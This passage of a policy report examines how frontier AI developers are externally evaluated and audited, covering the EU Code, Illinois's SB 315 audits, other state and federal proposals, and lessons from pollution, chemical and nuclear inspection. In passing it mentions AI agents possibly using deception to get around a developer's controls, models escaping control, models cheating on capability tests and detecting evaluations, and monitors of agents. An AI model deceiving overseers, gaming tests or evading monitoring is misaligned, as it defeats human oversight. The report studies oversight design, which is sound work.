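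A public score could have a similar effect to a licence if developers avoided evaluators with low scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want their planned standards authority to certify auditors in the United States. In Europe, a regulator that the developers don't control would judge evaluators, so evaluators would have less reason to fear losing their standing over an unwelcome finding.

On 27 November, the AI Office invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on evaluators who work inside developers. The questions in the European Commission's *Call for participants* include whether evaluators should see models that developers use only internally, on what grounds a developer may redact a report, and whether evaluators should have to wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed. The call cites the AI Evaluator Forum's letter and Apollo's principles as examples of what a proposal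 could cover.

This work could change what signatories must give evaluators even if nobody amends the Code. Signatories have promised evaluations that are at least "state of the art". If the AI Office concludes that the state of the art includes embedded evaluators, the terms METR negotiated with Anthropic could become a benchmark for other developers.

### Vague terms and scarce evaluators

Critics most often complain that the Code doesn't make clear what "appropriate" access means in practice. Its glossary defines the word as suitable and necessary for assessing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to these three standards. Their scheme makes the choice clearer, but it doesn't settle which standard applies to a given model, and the AI Office has not adopted it.

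The flexibility is somewhat useful because a fixed list of access methods would soon be out of date. Samwald and colleagues also ask signatories to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which gives grounds to object if a developer exploits a vague word. But the developer interprets the word first, and the AI Office may not see the result until after release. Guidance would help most if the AI Office published it, so that evaluators could cite it when they negotiate.

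Even evaluators with a clear right to deeper access may be unable to use it safely. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue for examining a model's internals and propose ways to do so securely. Charnock and colleagues, who include Tlaie, add that common standards would shorten negotiations and that developers could appoint one person to deal with evaluators, as companies do for assessments in other industries.

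Industry groups have also objected to the Commission's own powers. Three months before the Commission adopted its final rules on evaluations and fines, CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, called for "significant improvements" to the draft.

The shortage of evaluators is harder to fix, because it makes the second exception easier to use. A developer could offer unattractive terms, receive no suitable applications and release the model without an outside evaluation. The Code reduces this risk by requiring developers to search early and explain the outcome to the AI Office. A developer that announced its call two weeks before release would struggle to show an early search. But a public call of 20 business days followed by a test of the same length takes about eight weeks, which is a long time for companies that release new models every few months.

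Stricter independence rules could make the shortage of evaluators worse. If the AI Office lowered evaluators' scores for every past contract or staff link with a developer, fewer would qualify, and more developers could truthfully report that they had found no qualified evaluator. If it overlooked such ties, the evaluations would satisfy the Code but not persuade sceptics. Scoring qualifications and independence separately would help officials see whether a developer had chosen a capable evaluator with some ties or an independent one with little experience.

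## US state laws and federal bills on audits

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor once a year from 2028, whether or not it releases a new model. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026. It was then the only AI law in the United States with a third-party audit requirement, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Under the EU Code, by contrast, a developer can skip outside testing for a model it judges no riskier than an earlier one.

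### What the Illinois auditor checks

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the audit duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. The operations total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company whose models all stay below the computing threshold is exempt, however capable those models are. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets both conditions if that is later.

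Most of the audit concerns the company's "frontier AI framework", a document that the Act requires it to write, publish and follow. The framework describes how the company assesses catastrophic risks, protects the weights of unreleased models, responds to incidents and manages the risks of models it uses internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

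The developer writes this framework itself, and the Act doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of risk, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass its audit easily. The Act also doesn't require the auditor to test any model. An auditor could confirm that a company carried out every risk assessment it had promised without judging whether the conclusions were right. METR did judge the conclusions when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

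The auditor has a legal right to access, whereas METR and SecureBio have had to negotiate their access. According to the final text from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Because the audit checks compliance, the right probably covers test records and internal policies, but probably not model weights.

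The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It also lists the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the information they reviewed.

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI has few that are generally accepted. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, described the field as "still the Wild West" because no firm standard defines sufficient testing. The lack of standards matters more when auditors judge whether a model is safe than when they check whether a company followed its own procedures, which resembles ordinary compliance auditing.

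### Who sees the report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

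Officials can ask for the report, but the Act entitles them only to a version "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps in a lawsuit. The Act does not say who settles disputes over redactions. It also gives the auditor no explicit right to tell readers that the developer removed something important. METR was able to do so in its report on the Hugging Face attack.

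Suppose a developer promises in its framework to assess the risks of a new model before staff use it extensively, and the auditor finds that staff used one for six weeks without that assessment. The auditor's report would describe the lapse, the company's explanation and a recommendation. The developer might remove the model's name as a trade secret, but it would have to state what kind of information it removed and why. The attorney general could sue, because a company that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law.

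Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the same limits apply to failing to have an audit done. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3 per cent would be $15 million. Only the attorney general can bring a case. A damaging public report may worry a developer more than the fine, especially if its customers or insurers read it.

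The Act protects some employees who report dangers or violations, but only if they report to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, not to the auditor. A researcher who volunteered information to the auditor might therefore have no protection under this provision, which is a serious omission given OpenAI's dispute with Korbak over how he communicated with METR.

### New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53

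Two other states regulate the same companies without requiring audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
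| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives outside evaluators a right to see models or documents. SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose with each new model the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Illinois copied both provisions. A developer that used no outside evaluators could presumably comply by disclosing that fact, so these rules bring evaluators some publicity without giving them bargaining power.

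Incident reports go to the state, and the laws define an incident narrowly. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions as nearly identical. Under the Illinois definition, the Hugging Face attack might not have counted, because it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It could qualify only if the agents had used deception to get around OpenAI's own controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and that question might not be settled within the 72-hour reporting deadline.

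OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework of the three laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". It did so even though it will have to pay for the Illinois audits. However, similar state laws are also cheaper to follow than many different ones.

### California's two evaluator laws

In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that sets standards for independent verification organisations and another that creates a registry of AI evaluators. Neither law requires developers to hire these organisations or evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reported that state senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the standards law, also wants countries and AI companies to set up standards committees.

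Brown told Fathom that clients can't tell which evaluators are competent, and the two laws address this problem. A registry makes evaluators easier to find, and the standards could show which are qualified. California is trying to improve the supply of evaluators, while Illinois has created demand for them. A developer could meet its Illinois duty by hiring an organisation that satisfies California's standards, although Illinois doesn't require this.

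Newsom also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether California should require developers of the most powerful systems to host embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. A definition would also help Illinois, whose law relies on auditing standards that the field hasn't written yet. Virginia is at an earlier stage, and DLA Piper reports that its new law, SB 384, directs officials to study whether a system of verification organisations is feasible.

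### The federal bills in December 2026

By early December, Congress had passed none of the proposals to regulate frontier AI. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three they consider most serious: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table also includes a bill on national security reviews and a draft that Anthropic has circulated to legislators.

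| Proposal | Who evaluates | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the developer | Set safety standards and block a release |
| MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
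| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |
| American AI Security Act, by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler | The National Security Agency | Make release depend, in general, on carrying out the agency's recommendations |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Ask a federal judge to halt a model |

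The SAFE AI Act would change evaluators' access the most. Government staff would work inside the companies and test models both before developers used them internally and before they released them. The EU Code probably didn't require outside tests of the internal OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but this bill would have covered such a model. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

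CAISI could require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

Maloy, of Utah, is the draft's only Republican sponsor. She says in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that she supports it because it "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. The Commerce secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, government evaluators would not start work until about December 2028, when the first year of Illinois audits would be nearly over.

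Gottheimer's bill would require the kind of review that the June 2026 executive order left voluntary. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports his view that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

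Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, is weaker. Registered evaluators would assess each developer and its models periodically. Within 72 hours of completing an assessment, they would have to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent risk they found of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the department would be the only agency that could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

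Under those rules, the government would probably have had to persuade a judge before forcing Fable 5 off the market in June. This requirement protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

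Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November with an outline for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it includes embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", independent safety tests and government authority to block unsafe models. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor.

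### Whether federal law would replace state audits

The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have barred states from imposing new obligations on third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Trahan's revision of 19 November would keep stronger state laws. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state rules on outside evaluation, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) by the law firm Baker Botts.

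Illinois tried to prepare for federal preemption by letting developers follow a federal regime in place of the Illinois Act only if that regime also requires independent audits at least as strict. But this clause governs a choice that Illinois offers developers, so it could not stop Congress from overriding the state's law.

Democrats will control Congress from January. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership then, is drafting his own bill on testing and auditing. He has said he would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. President Trump still prefers "self-policing" by the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), so he might veto a strong bill.

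Under a voluntary September accord, a White House body called the SI Force has asked frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Developers may therefore choose their first auditors a year before the Illinois conflict rules apply and before any federal law defines who is qualified.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Illinois lets the developer do both. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids the developer and auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. These rules would bar Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, an investor in Goodfire, but not from auditing OpenAI, since the Act doesn't mention stakes held by a competitor. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consultancy that earns money by helping clients adopt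 a developer's models would have one.

A ban on conditional fees doesn't remove an auditor's incentive to keep a client. For example, an auditor might charge a developer $2 million a year and expect to keep the work for five years. If it wrote a harsh report in the first year, it would still collect that year's fee, but it could lose $8 million in later fees if the developer hired someone else. The Act doesn't require a developer to explain why it changed auditors.

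Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assembly member behind the state's two evaluator laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". She asked what they were leaving out of their reports to keep their access and contracts. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compared this arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Siegel-Singh proposed that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators.

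Anthropic has endorsed a common fund, but its draft bill would still let developers pay registered evaluators directly, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the outcome. A fund would be easy enough to organise. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the Act and could collect audit fees the same way. The fund would help much less if developers still picked the auditor, because auditors would still have a reason to please the company that chose them.

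Evaluators disagree about how much rules can achieve. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that people will always doubt the impartiality of a "pay-for-play business". He proposes an accreditation body above the auditors to make sure they all follow the same rules. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence thinks that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" today because the field is too undeveloped. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, supported the FRONTIER Act and called for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

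Freedman's condition about outcomes is essential because a market in which developers choose their verifiers could otherwise reward leniency, as the market for bond ratings did. Legal liability could discourage leniency if a verifier had to pay when a model it had approved caused harm. But Fathom says that the law on this is almost entirely unsettled, and that unlimited liability discourages people from entering a field that already has too few of them. A small evaluator also could not come close to paying for the damage from the catastrophes these laws target.

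Government evaluators would avoid the payment problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private market built from scratch. It also warns that a requirement for government approval is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models.

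Government evaluators answer to politicians, however. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, and they could give an embedded government team the same instruction. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise strong oversight with due process, but the bill's value to the public would depend on whether its final version protects the evaluators' right to publish.

Some specialists worry that required audits will become a formality. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries that companies will test their models for show, but thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both problems are plausible. The Illinois law is more vulnerable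 to the one O'Shaughnessy describes, because it measures a company against its own promises, though its requirement to assess internal controls in detail gives a determined auditor some room to go further.

Miranda Bogen, O'Shaughnessy's colleague, said outside testers can't change companies' behaviour "without a complementary suite of tools" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). In Illinois, the auditor can recommend improvements and the attorney general can seek a fine, but neither can order a developer to fix a model or withdraw it.

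## Required and voluntary inspection in other industries

Nobody has yet measured whether outside audits make AI safer. The first audits under the Illinois law are more than a year away, and the embedded programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI are weeks old. Older industries have a longer history of inspection. None of the main studies of those industries compares required and voluntary inspection within one industry, but they examine what happens when a company pays its own inspector and when nobody punishes a company for failing to meet standards.

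### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A plant that files no report risks closure, and a dishonest auditor can lose its certificate. But each plant chooses and pays its own auditor.

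Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that took both decisions away from the plants. The regulator approved the changes and had a place on the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. The sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

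- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned more.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also repeated some readings at these plants, without having told the auditors that this could happen.

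The old system produced unreliable reports. For suspended particles, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit, but the repeat checks found 59 per cent above it. The auditors placed 73 per cent of plants just below the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as legal. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but an audit of a textile plant should have cost around 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

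Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the pool paid them, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator was much more likely to punish the worst violations severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it exceeded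 the limit by less than half.

The result on emissions is less secure than the one on reporting. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped such values, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They also introduced the four changes together, so they could not separate the effects of each. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, a fixed fee does little if a plant can still shop for a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the tests. They also warn that the people doing the repeat checks might collude with the auditors over time.

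The law required every eligible plant in the experiment to be audited. The experiment therefore shows that this requirement alone did not produce honest reports, but it does not show how a voluntary system would have performed.

In Illinois, the audited company picks and pays its auditor, an arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market with a different arrangement. AI auditors may behave better than Gujarat's did because there are few of them, and Duflo and colleagues expect more honesty in a concentrated market, where each firm's reputation is worth more. But they add that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without a regulator's oversight.

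### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Responsible Care, the best-studied voluntary programme, followed a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association started the programme in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Members agreed to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

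*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies, using the emissions that about 1,500 firms reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996, weighted by toxicity. Members polluted more than similar non-members when the programme began, and King and Lenox found no evidence that they then improved faster. In some models members improved more slowly, but this difference was not significant after controlling for lasting differences between firms. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that the programme had not caused.

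A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), had a worse result for pollution. It estimated that members' plants had 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants between 1988 and 2001. But the same researchers found a safety benefit. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69 per cent reduction. A second method gave a much smaller estimate of about two accidents prevented a year for every 300 plants.

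These findings are compatible. An explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its staff, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. A voluntary code may work mainly where it helps companies do what they already have reason to do. If so, a voluntary body for AI developers would be more useful against the theft of model weights, or agents that break into the developer's own systems, than against harm to outsiders.

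Responsible Care tried to fix its weak enforcement by making third-party certification mandatory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. Nearly 1,200 member facilities still undergo the certification audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025).

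This suggests that an outside auditor is not enough to make a voluntary scheme effective. One possible explanation is that the original codes required management practices but set no emission levels, so a certifier that checked only the practices could honestly pass a company whose pollution had not fallen. The Illinois audits of AI developers have the same weakness.

Beyond Responsible Care, researchers disagree about whether voluntary pollution schemes work. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some studies that found them effective and others that found them useless or harmful. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who co-wrote the 2000 study, lists three features that the better programmes share: pressure from government or campaigners, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for revising the rules.

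### INPO and the resident inspectors

The US nuclear industry's programme has all of these features. Utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant. According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member. Members fund INPO, and their chief executives sit on its board. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reports that about 300 people work there, plus about 60 on loan from the industry.

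INPO's teams evaluate each plant periodically and list what needs to improve. The utility replies in writing to each point, and INPO follows up on the replies at the next evaluation. Between visits, INPO collects performance data. All plants now report the same data, so managers can compare theirs with the rest of the industry. INPO also sends members reports on mishaps so that other operators can avoid repeating them.

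The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government regulator, licenses the same plants. It keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007), which isn't legally binding, sets out how the NRC and INPO work together. INPO expects its members to let NRC inspectors read its evaluations at the plant, and NRC staff may watch an evaluation in progress. The NRC does its best to keep INPO's documents from the public. It normally leaves INPO to follow up INPO's findings, and pursues them itself only when there is a significant safety problem it can't reasonably address another way.

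The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has used the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as a threat against its members. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC could then do its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

King and Lenox draw on Joseph Rees's detailed study of INPO to explain why it did better than Responsible Care. Few companies were involved, regulation limited the competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The utilities also share a reputation. The NRC says INPO rests on the industry's recognition that any one utility's actions affect all the others. Confidentiality probably helps too, because operators can admit mistakes to each other without the press reporting them, while an official with legal powers can still see the record.

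Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The measured evidence of INPO's effects is weaker than this praise suggests. A 1998 MIT study modelled those effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But every utility joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was also regulating them all. According to Camacho, the country has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, but serious accidents are so rare that this is weak evidence of INPO's contribution.

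Two changes in 2026 are testing the system. Many companies now want to build new kinds of reactor, but only one of the nine in a federal pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April. Some of the others told Camacho that they might join later. The NRC is also inspecting less. Changes it adopted in March, together with earlier and proposed ones, cut its baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Nieh has justified many of the agency's changes by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. A government could similarly cite the standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning as a reason to do less itself.

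### What carries over to AI

INPO benefited from having few members, and frontier AI also has few companies. Those companies share a reputation to some extent, because a disaster at one would probably bring new rules for all of them. But utilities rarely compete with each other, so an operator loses little by explaining how a pump failed. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an honest account of why a model misbehaved may reveal how they trained it. INPO already has this problem with reactor start-ups that want to protect their designs. Some will not talk until they have non-disclosure agreements, which INPO is negotiating.

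The same overlap between evidence and trade secrets makes it harder to report to the public. An auditor in Gujarat can measure a chimney's emissions without learning any trade secrets. At Anthropic, much of METR's best evidence on the speed of research was commercially sensitive. The nuclear industry's solution would work fairly well for AI. Developers could keep the full report private but let a regulator's inspectors read it on site.

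Resident inspectors at nuclear plants are the closest match for embedded evaluators. Like them, the six METR employees at Anthropic can follow daily work and notice changes between formal assessments. But NRC inspectors represent an agency that can order a shutdown without the owner's consent, while METR is at Anthropic by agreement.

Repeat checks are harder to apply to AI. In Gujarat the same chimney could be checked again ten days later, but an AI developer may have updated its model by then. A second evaluator would need the exact version the first one tested, with the same tools and settings, so developers would have to keep all of these in working order. OpenAI did not do this for the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

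AI tests are also less settled than pollution measurements. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for example, depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. Two honest evaluators could therefore report very different numbers, and paying the first a bonus for agreeing with the second would encourage it to copy the second's method. Repeat checks would work better on plain facts, such as whether a monitor was running on a given day or whether staff completed a promised risk assessment before using a model.

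Unannounced checks would also be useful. Gujarat's auditors scheduled their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could run its filters properly on the day of the audit. Only the repeat checks were unannounced. A developer always knows when an outside evaluation is under way, and models increasingly show signs of detecting it too. Unannounced checks of records from ordinary use would avoid part of this problem, but they require standing access to the developer's systems.

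Random assignment depends on having enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, with more capacity than the new system needed. Few organisations evaluate AI models, and perhaps only two or three could competently assess a particular risk, such as help with biological weapons. A regulator could still choose from that short list, which would end the developer's control over the choice even if the selection was not very random. Changing auditors every year would be wasteful, however. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must spend a lot of time getting to know the client, as it clearly would with an AI developer.

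### Four levels of assurance

Gujarat's regulator received the same report form whether an auditor had taken careful measurements or invented them. Readers of AI assessments face a milder version of this problem, because a report can be called an independent evaluation whether the evaluators spent four days with a model or three months inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. These levels are separate from Charnock and colleagues' access levels, AL1 to AL3.

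- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and it covers risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
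- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction, with fewer assumptions that the auditor has to take for granted. It isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any deception by the company that was serious enough to matter. It isn't feasible yet either.

Suppose a developer says that it monitors all the AI agents its staff use. At the lowest level, an auditor might read the company's description of the monitor and test whether it catches a few planted examples. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview staff and compare the monitor's records with other records of what the agents did. At the highest level, the auditor would have to rule out that the company had hidden some agents or altered the records. METR and Redwood took a step in this direction when they checked OpenAI's transcripts against the agents' message board, but they could not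 have proved that nobody had also tampered with the board.

Even an audit at a high level can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, with automated monitoring of things that change quickly and extra reviews after a major release or incident.

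They also want someone to check the auditors' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit body that supervises the auditors of American public companies. An equivalent body for AI could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the body's standards. Developers and auditors would also agree to standard terms so that developers could not shop around for a lenient auditor.

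### A pooled fund for assessors

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose something close to Gujarat's central pool. Leading developers would each pay a suggested 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common AI Assessment Fund. For companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion, this comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to the audit fees of large American companies.

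The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and an independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications, rotate assessors after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie cite Enron, an energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions from it in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud.

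The Gujarat results support the central idea, especially combining payment with selection, but the experiment did not test who should supply the money. The researchers raised it themselves, so no plant could threaten to withdraw its share. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to provide the initial money and bring in the founding members. If contributions stayed voluntary, the fund's managers would have a reason to avoid assessors whom the largest contributors disliked. A compulsory levy would remove much of that pressure.

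Independent payment also would not by itself give an assessor access. Even if the fund chose a demanding evaluator, the developer could limit it to four days and a narrow question. The plants in Gujarat had to use the auditor they were assigned, and the regulator could close a plant that filed no audit. Developers could still choose a weak assessment unless a fund for AI assessors had similar backing, including a legal right to enough access and time.
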